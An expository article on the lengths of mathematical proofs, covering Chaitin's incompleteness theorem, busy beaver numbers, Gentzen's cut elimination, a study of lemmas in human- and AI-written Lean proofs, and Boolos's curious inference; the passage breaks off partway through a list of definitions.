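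Suppose the program halts and prints x. Then K(x) is at most c + log₂ L. But T proves "K(x) > L", and a consistent T proves no false Π1 sentences, so K(x) is greater than L. Hence L < c + log₂ L, which is false for every sufficiently large L. For such L the program searches forever, so T has no proof of "K(x) > L" for any x. Yet "K(x) > L" is true for all but a millionth of the strings x of any length above L + 20.

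Chaitin's argument resembles a paradox due to G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words" seems to name that number in 13 words. Chaitin replaced "nobody can name" with "T proves that no short program prints", and the contradiction disappears because the search for such a proof never ends.

Earlier proofs assumed that every theorem of the form "K(x) > L" is true. In the 2001 mailing-list post *Re: Chaitin*, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen accepted a version by the logician Harvey Friedman that assumes only that T is consistent.

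The threshold for ZFC is probably quite low. We can estimate it by using Turing machines as the programs, and the proof still works. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s and has a fixed number of internal states. For each state and symbol it can read, its table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. With n states, the table has 2n entries with 4n + 1 possibilities each, so it takes about 2n × log₂(4n + 1) bits.

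BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice and proves the same arithmetical sentences. The machine's table takes about 4,200 bits. Chaitin's program makes a similar search, but it also has to recognise sentences of the form "K(x) > L" and print x. If we guess that this takes another 215 states, the table has about 9,200 bits, so ZFC cannot prove that any string has complexity much above 9,200 bits, or a little over one kilobyte. If the whole program needs 860 states, the threshold is still only about 2.5 kilobytes.

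Unlike G_n, "K(x) > L" does not reduce to a finite check, so a longer proof does not help. Proving it for L above the threshold requires a new axiom, and Chaitin's theorem then applies to the enlarged theory with a higher threshold.

### The surprise examination and the second incompleteness theorem

A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that no student will know the evening before that it is coming. A student reasons that it cannot be on Friday, because everyone would know by Thursday evening. This makes Thursday the last possible day, so the same reasoning rules out Thursday, then Wednesday, and so on. The teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and everyone is surprised.

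Kritchman and Raz (2010) turned this reasoning into a proof of Gödel's second theorem in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*. The number of incompressible strings corresponds to the day of the exam, as *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) explains. Let L be large enough for Chaitin's theorem to apply, and let m be the number of strings of L + 1 bits with K(x) > L.

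Suppose that T proves Con(T). T can carry out Chaitin's argument, so it also proves that no T-proof of "K(x) > L" exists for any x. The rest of the argument then takes place inside T:

1. There are 2^(L+1) strings of L + 1 bits and fewer programs of at most L bits, so m is at least 1.
2. Suppose m = 1. Every other string of L + 1 bits has a short program, and T can verify this by running it. T also proves that m is at least 1, so T proves "K(x) > L" for the one string that is left. This contradicts Chaitin's theorem, so m is at least 2.
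3. Suppose m = 2. T again verifies short programs for all the other strings. Since it has now proved that m is at least 2, it proves "K(x) > L" for both of the remaining ones. So m is at least 3.
4. Continuing in this way, T eventually proves that m is greater than 2^(L+1), which is more than the number of strings of that length.

T is therefore inconsistent, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T). Kritchman and Raz also suggest resolving the paradox by rejecting the student's hidden assumption that one can prove the consistency of the theory in which the student reasons. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

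### Does the threshold measure the strength of a theory?

Chaitin interpreted his theorem as a limit on information. He wanted to be able to say that someone with "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem" cannot derive the theorem from the axioms. This is partly correct, because the search program contains the axioms of T, so T cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds that of the axioms by more than a fixed amount.

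Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues against two stronger, widely accepted claims. One is that the complexity of the axioms measures how powerful a theory is. The other is that the threshold, the smallest L for which T proves no sentence "K(x) > L", depends only on this complexity.

Simple examples contradict the claim about power. A long list of equations n = n, for randomly chosen large numbers n, has high complexity, but every equation follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself. Raatikainen also notes that the axioms of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, seem to be more complex than those of ZFC.

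A stronger theory need not have a higher threshold either. Michiel van Lambalgen pointed out in 1989 that infinitely many theories of different strengths between PA and ZF have the same threshold, and that nobody knew how to show that the threshold of ZF is higher than that of PA. Raatikainen replied that this question is not well defined, because the answer depends on how one codes programs. He numbers the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and defines K(x) as the number of the first one that prints x. He then constructs a numbering in which program 0 searches for a ZFC-proof that some string has complexity above 0 in that numbering. By Chaitin's argument, this program never halts, so every sound theory from Robinson arithmetic up to ZFC has threshold 0.

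Raatikainen grants that such a numbering is bizarre but denies that any numbering is the natural one. Even if we consider only ordinary programming languages, K(x) is defined only up to an additive constant, which could be larger than the difference between the thresholds of PA and ZF.

Another of his arguments does not depend on an odd numbering. It starts with Robinson arithmetic and adds, for each non-halting program below a certain size, the true axiom that the program never halts. The new theory can prove what the remaining programs output, so it proves every true sentence "K(x) > L" for L below that size. With enough of these axioms, its threshold is higher than that of second-order arithmetic. But it has no induction scheme and proves hardly any ordinary mathematics.

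In the 2001 exchange, another participant proposed that the information content of the axioms at least gives an upper bound on strength. Raatikainen replied that something like this might hold, but he doubted it was interesting and worried that it would suggest a correlation where there is none.

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, try to save Chaitin's principle by measuring, roughly, a sentence's complexity minus its length. The equation n = n for a long random n then no longer counts as highly complex, because its complexity comes only from its length. They prove that, under this measure, the theorems of a sound, consistent, finitely specified theory with enough arithmetic have bounded complexity. Any sentence significantly more complex than the theory is therefore unprovable in it.

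This is a weaker claim than Chaitin's slogan suggests, because a sentence below the bound can be unprovable too. They also state that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, but this depends on how one defines the probability. The sentence "0 = 0 or B" is provable for every B, and the number of sentences grows at most exponentially with their length. Sentences of this form therefore cannot become a vanishing share of all sentences, nor can provable sentences become a vanishing share of the true ones. According to *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023), nobody had yet found a satisfactory measure.

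### Random axioms

Chaitin's theorem suggests a simple way to get new axioms. We toss a coin n times to get a string x, and add "K(x) ≥ n − 1000" to PA. By the counting argument, the new axiom is false with probability less than 2^(−1000). If n is large, PA does not prove it.

Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, examine what such axioms can prove. They use a more general rule. If PA proves that at most a fraction δ of the members of a finite set lack some property, one may pick a member at random and add the axiom that it has the property. One can repeat this as long as the fractions add up to at most a chosen ε, which keeps the probability of adding a false axiom to at most ε.

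The method is safe, but for any particular sentence φ that PA does not already prove, the chance of drawing an axiom that helps prove φ is at most δ, the same bound as for drawing a false axiom. Suppose that more than a fraction δ of the possible axioms would each let PA prove φ. PA proves that at most a fraction δ of the possible axioms are false, so it proves that at least one of these helpful axioms is true. Since φ follows from each of them, PA proves φ by cases, contrary to assumption.

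This also bears on the dispute about strength. Adding a random axiom for a million-bit string to PA almost certainly raises PA's threshold far above the estimate for ZFC. But the axiom almost certainly does not help PA prove any particular theorem, chosen in advance, that ZFC proves and PA does not.

Random axioms may still shorten proofs. The argument by cases can require exponentially many cases, and Bienvenu and colleagues show that a general method for removing random axioms from proofs with only a polynomial increase in length would imply NP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than NP.

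Their proof uses a known protocol in which a checker with limited time uses random numbers to verify an answer to a PSPACE problem. At each stage the checker must confirm that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points of a large finite field, so the sentence "if they agree at r, they agree everywhere" is true for most r. Adding this sentence as an axiom for a random r replaces a long verification with a single calculation. These axioms are about polynomials, so the result does not show that axioms of the form "K(x) > L" shorten proofs as much.

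Carefully chosen complexity axioms prove much more than random ones. Let r_n be the alphabetically first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints. Bienvenu and colleagues show that PA with the single axiom "K(r_n) ≥ n" proves every true Π1 sentence of complexity up to about n. If ZFC is consistent, these sentences include Con(ZFC) for large enough n.

The argument uses the axiom to get a time limit for halting. Every n-bit string before r_n has a program shorter than n bits, so we can run all such programs until these strings have appeared. Say this takes t steps. Now suppose that a program p, somewhat shorter than n bits, halts after more than t steps. We could then run p, count its steps, and run all programs shorter than n bits for that many steps. The first n-bit string that had not appeared would be r_n. This would give a program for r_n shorter than n bits, which the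 axiom rules out. So any such p either halts within t steps or never halts. PA can carry out this argument, and every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that some program searching for a counterexample never halts.

No program can compute r_n from n, and a randomly drawn n-bit string equals r_n with probability 2^(−n). Knowing the strings is also not enough, because if we weaken the axioms to "K(r_n) ≥ n − c log n" for a suitable constant c, all of them together no longer prove every true Π1 sentence.

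### Busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver number BB(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state Turing machine takes when it starts on a tape of 0s. It also gives a time limit, since an n-state machine that is still running on this tape after BB(n) steps will never halt. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem.

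Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that BB(5) = 47,176,870, the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years. Their proof in the Coq proof assistant, now called Rocq, enumerates 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research digest, reports that Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude in July 2026 to translate almost all of the proof into Lean. The proofs for the last two machines were translated by 25 July.

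BB(6) is still unknown. Its current lower bound, from June 2025, is an exponential tower of 10s. The tower's height is the value of a second tower of 10s, whose own height is the value of a tower of eight 10s. But a large value does not by itself prevent a proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that the halting of one six-state machine, Antihydra, depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers. At the end of July 2026, 1,064 six-state machines remained undecided.

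For some n, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n). There is a 215-state machine that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, and ZF cannot prove the true value b of BB(215). A proof of that value, combined with a simulation of the machine's first b steps, would give a proof in ZF that the machine never halts. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The same holds for every larger n, and for ZFC. PA with the true value of BB(215) as an axiom does prove Con(ZF).

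Researchers have reduced the size of such machines considerably since the first explicit example:

| Date | States |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 |
| July 2023 | 745 |
| July 2024 | 643 |
| August 2025 | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 |

BusyBeaverWiki notes that the 7,910-state machine relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof. For the last three records, it links to Rocq files that the contributors wrote with the help of AI systems. In November 2026, the Mastodon mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed news of a 192-state machine for New Foundations, a different set theory. This machine does not lower the record for ZFC, because the announcement ties New Foundations to much weaker theories, whose consistency ZFC proves.

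The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. The lower limit relies on the proof of BB(5)'s value. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, ZF can formalize everything this proof uses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that the smallest such n is at most 20. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, written in 2025 after the new lower bounds for BB(6), he wondered whether he should lower that bound to 7, 8 or 9.

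## Removing lemmas: how cut elimination makes proofs grow

Gödel's speedups come from new axioms, but lemmas can also shorten proofs enormously without any new axioms. In 1935 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that pure logic never needs lemmas, by giving a mechanical procedure that turns any proof into one without them. But the new proof may have more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

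### The sequent calculus and the cut rule

Gentzen's system, the sequent calculus, works with expressions of the form Γ ⊢ C, called sequents. Γ is a list of assumptions, and the sequent means that C follows from them. (His version for ordinary logic also allows several formulas on the right, read as joined by "or".) A proof is a tree of sequents. At the leaves are trivial sequents A ⊢ A, and every other sequent follows from the one or two directly above it by a rule. Each connective and quantifier has rules for introducing it on the right and on the left. The rules for → are:

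- Right: from Γ, A ⊢ B, infer Γ ⊢ A → B. To prove an implication, assume A and derive B.
- Left: from Γ ⊢ A and Γ, B ⊢ C, infer Γ, A → B ⊢ C. To use an implication, prove A and continue with B.

In both rules, every formula in the upper sequents reappears in the lower one, either whole or as part of a larger formula. The cut rule is different:

- Cut: from Γ ⊢ A and Γ, A ⊢ C, infer Γ ⊢ C.

Here A is a lemma. One branch of the tree proves it, the other uses it, and it no longer appears in the conclusion. If Γ is empty, the rule is essentially modus ponens.

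The cut rule resembles the left rule for the implication A → A. From the same two sequents, the left rule infers Γ, A → A ⊢ C, which is the result of the cut with one trivial extra assumption. So we can replace every cut with this rule if we add such assumptions to the theorem. According to *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026), the size of the proof then grows at most quadratically. Gentzen's theorem removes the cuts without adding any assumptions, but the proof can then grow far more.

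### Gentzen's procedure

Suppose the lemma is B → D, its proof ends with the right rule, and the proof that uses it ends with the left rule. Then we already have proofs of three sequents:

1. Γ, B ⊢ D, from the proof of the lemma
2. Γ ⊢ B, from its use
3. Γ, D ⊢ C, also from its use

A cut on B combines sequents 2 and 1 into Γ ⊢ D, and a cut on D combines this with sequent 3 into Γ ⊢ C. Two cuts on shorter formulas replace the cut on B → D. If the lemma is "for all x, B(x)" and the later proof uses B(t), we put t for x throughout the lemma's proof and cut on B(t). If the last rule in either branch acts on a formula other than the one being cut, we move the cut above that rule. Gentzen showed that we can always order these steps so that the process ends with no cuts left.

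Cut elimination makes a proof grow because it replaces each use of a lemma with a copy of the lemma's proof. A lemma used ten times needs ten copies, and each copy may use other lemmas, whose proofs must be copied in turn.

In the resulting cut-free proof, every formula is part of the theorem or its assumptions, except that different expressions may replace the variables. This is called the subformula property. It implies that pure logic is consistent, because no rule except cut can end in ⊢ ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. It also helps programs that search for proofs, since they do not have to invent lemmas. From a cut-free proof of "there is an x with B(x)", where B has no quantifiers, we can also extract a finite list of expressions t₁, ..., tₙ such that "B(t₁) or ... or B(tₙ)" is a propositional tautology. This is a case of Herbrand's theorem.

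### Climbing a tower of 2s

Let I be a property of numbers. We assume I(0) and "for all x, I(x) → I(x + 1)", together with a few laws of addition and exponentiation such as 0 + x = x and 2^(x+1) = 2^x + 2^x. We do not assume an induction axiom for I, because it would let us prove in a few lines that every number has the property.

Let T₀ = 0 and Tᵢ₊₁ = 2^(Tᵢ). From T₂ = 2 on, this is the tower function. The goal is to prove I(Tₖ). We could start from I(0) and use the second assumption Tₖ times, but some lemmas give a much shorter proof:

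- A₀(x) is I(x).
- Aᵢ₊₁(x) is "for all y, Aᵢ(y) → Aᵢ(y + 2^x)".

A₁(x), for example, means that from any number with property I we can jump ahead by 2^x and land on another number with the property. For every i, we prove three facts:

1. Aᵢ(0).
2. For all x, Aᵢ(x) → Aᵢ(x + 1).
3. For all x, Aᵢ₊₁(x) → Aᵢ(2^x).

For i = 0, facts 1 and 2 are the assumptions about I. Suppose we have facts 1 and 2 for some i. Aᵢ₊₁(0) means that Aᵢ(y) implies Aᵢ(y + 1), which is fact 2 for i. To get fact 2 for i + 1, assume Aᵢ₊₁(x) and Aᵢ(y). Applying Aᵢ₊₁(x) once gives Aᵢ(y + 2^x). Applying it again, with y + 2^x in place of y, gives Aᵢ(y + 2^x + 2^x), which is Aᵢ(y + 2^(x+1)). Fact 3 follows from Aᵢ₊₁(x) with y = 0, since we have Aᵢ(0).

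To prove I(Tₖ), we start from Aₖ(0), which is Aₖ(T₀). Applying Fact 3 k times gives Aₖ₋₁(T₁), then Aₖ₋₂(T₂), and so on down to A₀(Tₖ), which is I(Tₖ).

Each level takes the same number of lines, so the line count grows in proportion to k. The formulas also get longer. Aᵢ₊₁ contains Aᵢ twice, so A₆ contains I 64 times. Pudlak avoids this doubling with a construction due to Robert Solovay that gives equivalent formulas, each containing the previous one only once. The number of symbols in the whole proof then grows only like a fixed power of k.

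A cut-free proof cannot use the lemmas Aᵢ, because they are not parts of the assumptions or the goal. Removing its quantifier steps leaves a finite list of instances of the assumptions, with particular numbers in place of the variables, that implies I(Tₖ) by propositional reasoning alone. Pudlak shows that this list must be enormous, because it must include the step "I(j) → I(j + 1)" for every j below Tₖ. Suppose it leaves out the step for some j. If we interpret I(x) as "x is at most j", then I(0) is true, the laws of arithmetic are true, and every step on the list is true, because only the missing step fails. But I(Tₖ) is false, so the list does not imply it.

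The list therefore contains every step from 0 up to Tₖ, so the cut-free proof has at least Tₖ lines. At k = 5, this is at least 65,536 lines. At k = 6, the proof with lemmas gets one more level, while the cut-free proof needs at least 2^65,536 lines.

### How bad the growth can get

The height of the tower depends mainly on how complex the lemmas are. If a proof has size n and its formulas have depth (nesting of connectives and quantifiers) at most d, then by the bound in Pudlak's chapter the same statement has a cut-free proof whose size is at most a tower of 2s with n at the top and a height proportional to d. Each time the procedure lowers the depth of the most complex lemmas by one, the height of the proof tree can grow from h to about 2^h, and the procedure may have to do this d times.

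Other bounds do not use formula depth. For a short theorem, any proof of n symbols has an equivalent proof whose formulas have depth at most about √n, so a tower of height proportional to √n is enough to bound the cut-free proof. Krajíček and Pudlák (1988) show in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* that if a sequent of m symbols has a proof of k lines, the number of lines in its shortest cut-free proof is at most a tower whose height is m plus a constant times k. Orevkov (1984), in *Upper bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, gives a similar bound on the height of the proof tree.

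Richard Statman's *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem* (1979) and Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) showed that no method of removing cuts could avoid this growth. No exponential tower of fixed height bounds the length of the shortest cut-free proof in terms of the length of the original.

Orevkov's formulas contain a single relation P and no function symbols. We can read P(a, b, c) as "c = a + 2^b". The assumptions are that one can always add 2^0, and that adding 2^y twice is the same as adding 2^(y+1). The conclusion is that a certain tower of 2s exists. Proofs with cuts grow only linearly in the height of this tower. For one case, *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* gives 253 sequents for a proof with cuts, against at least 10^19,200 clauses for a proof by resolution, a method common in automated theorem provers.

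Even a small relaxation of the cut-free rules can make a difference of this size. One such relaxation is to allow quantifier shifts, such as rewriting "P or (for all x, Q(x))" as "for all x, (P or Q(x))". *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* credits Juan Aguilera and Matthias Baaz with showing that no exponential tower of fixed height bounds how much longer cut-free proofs can become without these shifts.

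Because the growth is so large, a theory can be inconsistent without anyone being able to write down a contradiction. Pudlak describes a construction that goes back to Parikh's 1971 paper. It starts with any true theory of arithmetic and a number H, which is a tower of 2s of height 2^100. It adds a new property I with the axioms I(0), "I(x) → I(x + 1)" and "not I(H)", but does not extend the induction scheme to formulas that mention I. The theory is inconsistent, since H steps lead from I(0) to I(H). But cut elimination would turn a proof of a contradiction with far fewer than 2^100 symbols into a cut-free proof too short to contain all these steps. If the step from j to j + 1 is missing, interpreting I(x) as "x is at most j" makes every axiom instance in the proof true, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. Nobody can write down 2^100 symbols, which is about 10^30.

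Cut elimination also requires that the towers exist, which some weak theories cannot prove. The theories of bounded arithmetic do not prove that 2^x exists for every x, and they cannot prove the cut-elimination theorem either. In these theories, "no proof ends in a contradiction" and "no cut-free proof ends in a contradiction" are therefore two different kinds of consistency.

### Why propositional logic escapes the tower

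Without quantifiers, removing lemmas makes a proof grow at most exponentially. We can find a cut-free proof of a propositional sequent by applying the rules backwards from it. Each step removes one connective and leaves at most two sequents to prove. If the sequent has n connectives, every branch ends after at most n steps, so there are at most 2^n branches. This bound depends only on the length of the theorem, so it holds however short the proof with lemmas is.

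The argument fails for first-order logic because an assumption such as "for all x, I(x) → I(x + 1)" remains available after we have used it for one number. A backward search can keep applying it to new numbers, so its branches may never end. As with theories of arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

Exponential growth occurs in propositional logic. Statman found a family of tautologies that have short proofs in the sequent calculus with cut, but whose cut-free proofs are exponentially long if they have to be trees. In a tree, each sequent can be used only once, so a sequent needed twice must be proved twice. If sequents can be reused, these tautologies have cut-free proofs of polynomial size. *A Subatomic Proof System for Decision Trees* (2021) also gives polynomial-size proofs in a different cut-free system, where a tautology of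 m symbols from this family has a proof whose size grows at most like m^2.5.

When cuts are available, reusing lines makes little difference to proof size. Krajíček proved that any proof in the usual systems can be converted into a tree-shaped proof that is only polynomially larger. In propositional logic, each line of the new proof is the conjunction of all the old lines so far, so nothing has to be derived twice.

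### Lemmas in machine-written Lean proofs

Few lemmas in ordinary mathematics shorten proofs nearly this much. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much lemmas shorten Lean proofs written by people and by AI systems. A Lean user can state an intermediate claim with the command `have`, prove it, and then use it in the rest of the proof. This step is a cut, and removing it means replacing each use of the claim with its proof.

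A claim that is never used makes a proof longer, and so does a claim used only once, because naming it takes a little space. A claim with a proof of p steps and u uses saves space exactly when (u − 1)p is greater than u + 1. For example, a claim with a ten-step proof and three uses saves space, since 20 is greater than 4.

Aryal sampled at random from 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of mathematics written by one of its models, and compiled 96 of them. Aryal compared these with mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of human contributors wrote and reviewed, and used two human research projects outside mathlib as a further reference. Aryal compiled everything against the same version of mathlib and measured the proof terms, the expressions that Lean's kernel checks. The main comparisons cover about 26,000 proofs from OpenAI's library and 143,000 from mathlib, each with at least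 ten steps.

| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs that their claims make longer | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of available compression realized | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The gap between 40% and 13% is mostly due to how often the proofs contain claims. Among proofs with at least one claim, the claims add about 85% to the length in OpenAI's library and about 76% in mathlib. In both libraries, most claims are used exactly once. Such a claim can still help a reader follow the argument, so the extra length is not always a fault.

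To measure the available compression, Aryal removed every cut and looked for identical subproofs in the result. Naming each repeated subproof wherever this saves space gives one total saving. Keeping only the claims in the original proof that save space gives a second total. The realized share is the second saving as a percentage of the first.

Part of the difference comes from Lean's automated tactics. The tactic `omega`, for example, decides statements of simple arithmetic and writes a certificate into the proof term. These certificates often contain repeated pieces, which an author cannot name. OpenAI's proofs use automation in 21% of cases and mathlib's in 4%, so Aryal also compared only the proofs that use none and found a smaller gap.

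Naming repeated subproofs would shorten the average proof only a little, by about 8% in OpenAI's library and 3% in mathlib. The claims that save space save slightly more per proof in OpenAI's library than in mathlib. But OpenAI's other claims add more length than these save, so claims make the average OpenAI proof about 2.5% longer overall, while they make the average mathlib proof about 1% shorter. The realized share counts only the claims that save space, and OpenAI's is lower because its proofs contain about three times as much repetition to remove.

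Several first impressions did not survive Aryal's controls:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation.
- They at first seemed to offer more room for compression through their own claims. Among proofs without automation, the difference was no longer statistically significant.
- In the first 67 projects, lemmas stated as separate theorems seemed to save more in OpenAI's library than in mathlib. This difference also lost its significance when Aryal included the rest of the sample.

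None of the collections comes close to the tower example. Growth beyond a single exponential requires a lemma of positive rank, Aryal's term for how deeply implications nest to the left. A simple implication P → Q has rank 1, and the lemma Aᵢ has rank i. In mathlib, 79% of the claims have rank 0. Some mathlib proofs with hundreds of nested claims would still become more than 2^300 times longer without them, but in every collection the author's own claims could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs.

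This preprint has a single author, Aryal, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote all the software for it. Aryal tested the measurements against theorems they had to satisfy. One test at first failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors that Aryal then corrected. The code is public, so others can rerun it.

In this sample, OpenAI's proofs state more claims that save no space and leave more identical subproofs unnamed than the human proofs do. The results do not show that machine authorship is the cause. Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them, and the human research projects, which had no such editing, fall between mathlib and OpenAI's library on the measures in the table. The comparison includes only two such projects.

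The method also misses the compression that comes from proving one general lemma and applying it to different numbers, because it counts two subproofs as a repetition only if they are identical. A Lean proof of I(65,536) that went through all 65,536 steps one at a time would contain almost no repetition by this measure, although the lemmas Aᵢ would reduce it to about a page.

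## Boolos's inference: one page in second-order logic, impossibly long in first-order logic

Lemmas can make first-order proofs vastly shorter, but even with lemmas, some first-order conclusions have no proof of practical length. In 1987 the American logician George Boolos published an example in *A Curious Inference*. Its short conclusion follows from five premises in first-order logic, but any first-order derivation would be too long for anyone to ever write out. In second-order logic, which also has variables for sets of objects, it has a proof of about a page.

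### The premises and the conclusion

The inference uses a name 1, a one-place function s, a two-place function f and a property D. The premises are:

1. For all n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For all x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
3. For all n and x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. D(1).
5. For all x, if D(x) then D(sx).

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

We can read the inference as a claim about the positive integers, with sx meaning x + 1. Then ssss1 is 5, and the conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. Premises 1 and 2 give f(n, 1) = 2 and f(1, x) = 2x. Premise 3 computes each row from the row above it. For n = 2 it gives f(2, x + 1) = 2 × f(2, x), so f(2, x) is 2^x. For n = 3 it gives f(3, x + 1) = 2^f(3, x), so f(3, x) is the tower function.

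| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 2s |
| f(5, x) | 2 | 4 | a tower of 65,536 2s | f(4, f(5, 3)) |

The value in the conclusion, f(5, 5), equals f(4, f(5, 4)). Functions of this kind are named after the mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann. f(n, n) eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function.

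The inference is valid in first-order logic, so the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, whatever 1, s, f and D stand for. The premises include no induction axiom, and they allow two different objects to have the same successor. They are all true even in a world with a single object that is its own successor and has the property D. In his 1936 claim, Gödel compared theories that each had their own axioms of arithmetic. Here both proofs start from the same five premises, so the difference in length comes entirely from the logic.

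### Why every first-order derivation is too long

The obvious derivation first calculates the value of f and then climbs to it. Here is the calculation for f(2, 2):

1. f(s1, s1) = f(1, f(s1, 1)), by premise 3
2. f(1, f(s1, 1)) = f(1, s1), by premise 1
3. f(1, s1) = ssf(1, 1), by premise 2
4. ssf(1, 1) = sss1, by premise 1

So f(2, 2) is 4, and three uses of premise 5 lead from D(1) to D(sss1). For f(5, 5), the same method uses premise 5 f(5, 5) − 1 times. A proof without lemmas cannot skip any of these steps, for the same reason as in the tower example.

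Lemmas shorten the first-order derivation, but it remains far too long to write out. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes Boolos's result that every derivation of the conclusion in the system of Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic* has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is an exponential tower of 65,536 2s. Boolos warns the reader not to confuse this number with 2^65,536, which is tiny by comparison.

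Mates's system is a form of natural deduction, so its proofs can use lemmas. A proof of Boolos's inference must still be extremely long, because removing the lemmas from a proof of N symbols gives a proof whose length is at most a tower of 2s with height proportional to N. The resulting cut-free proof must contain f(5, 5) − 1 steps, and f(5, 5) is itself a tower of 2s with height f(4, f(5, 4) − 1). N therefore has to be roughly as large as that height, so Boolos's f(4, 4) is a very cautious lower bound.

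### The second-order proof

Second-order logic, like second-order arithmetic, has the comprehension principle, by which every formula φ(x) defines a set of objects. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. On the intended reading N is the set of positive integers, but its definition uses only 1 and s.

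The proof uses two preliminary facts. N is contained in every inductive set, by definition. N is also inductive itself, because 1 is in every inductive set, and if x is in every inductive set, so is sx. These facts take the place of an induction axiom, so to show that everything in N has some property, it is enough to show that the set of objects with that property is inductive.

What remains is a double induction, which Ketland presents as follows:

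1. The set of all y with f(1, y) in N is inductive. It contains 1, because f(1, 1) = s1 by premise 1. If f(1, y) is in N, then so is f(1, sy), because by premise 2 it equals ssf(1, y). So f(1, y) is in N for every y in N.
2. Call x good if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Step 1 shows that 1 is good.
3. Suppose x is good, and consider the set of all y with f(sx, y) in N. It contains 1, because f(sx, 1) = s1. If f(sx, y) is in N, then f(x, f(sx, y)) is in N too, because x is good. By premise 3 this is f(sx, sy), so the set is inductive, and therefore sx is good.
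4. Steps 2 and 3 show that the set of good objects is inductive, so it contains all of N. Hence f(x, y) is in N for all x and y in N.
5. N contains ssss1, so it contains f(ssss1, ssss1).
6. By premises 4 and 5, the set of objects with the property D is inductive, so it contains N. Therefore D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

The proof never calculates f(5, 5). In step 3, f(sx, y) may be unimaginably large, but the proof uses only the fact that it is in N. The first-order derivation has to reach this number one successor at a time, whereas the second-order proof needs only one general fact about f. If we replace both 5s with 100, the second-order proof grows only by the extra symbols needed to write 100 and show that it is in N. Benzmüller and Kerber note in *A Lost Proof* (2001) that such variations make the first-order proof exceed any given bound on its length.

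Boolos's own version differs slightly, following the objects that are both in N and have the property D. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland 2005) puts the unabbreviated proof at less than a page, while the later Isabelle article puts a complete formalization at a few pages.

The definition of N quantifies over all sets, including N itself. A first-order formula about the objects cannot do this, so the crucial lemma, that N is closed under f, has no first-order counterpart. The philosopher Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, wondered how much comprehension the argument needs and guessed that it needs comprehension for formulas with one universal quantifier over sets. One instance of this comprehension is enough, because only N requires a quantifier over sets. First-order formulas that mention N define every other set in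 the proof.

### What machines found and what people supplied

In 2007, Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown encoded Boolos's proof in two proof assistants, Mizar and OMEGA, in roughly as much detail as Boolos gave. Ketland added two versions for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in 2022. One has 18 lemmas and follows Boolos fairly closely, and the other has 14 and follows the proof above. Isabelle's proof search verified each lemma quickly, but Ketland had to choose the definitions and state the lemmas.

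Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested how much of this automated provers could do on their own. They used provers for higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic to sets of sets and beyond. Given only the premises and the conclusion, none of these provers could solve the problem. The team then added two definitions:

- ind(X): X is an inductive set.
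- p(x, y): f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set.

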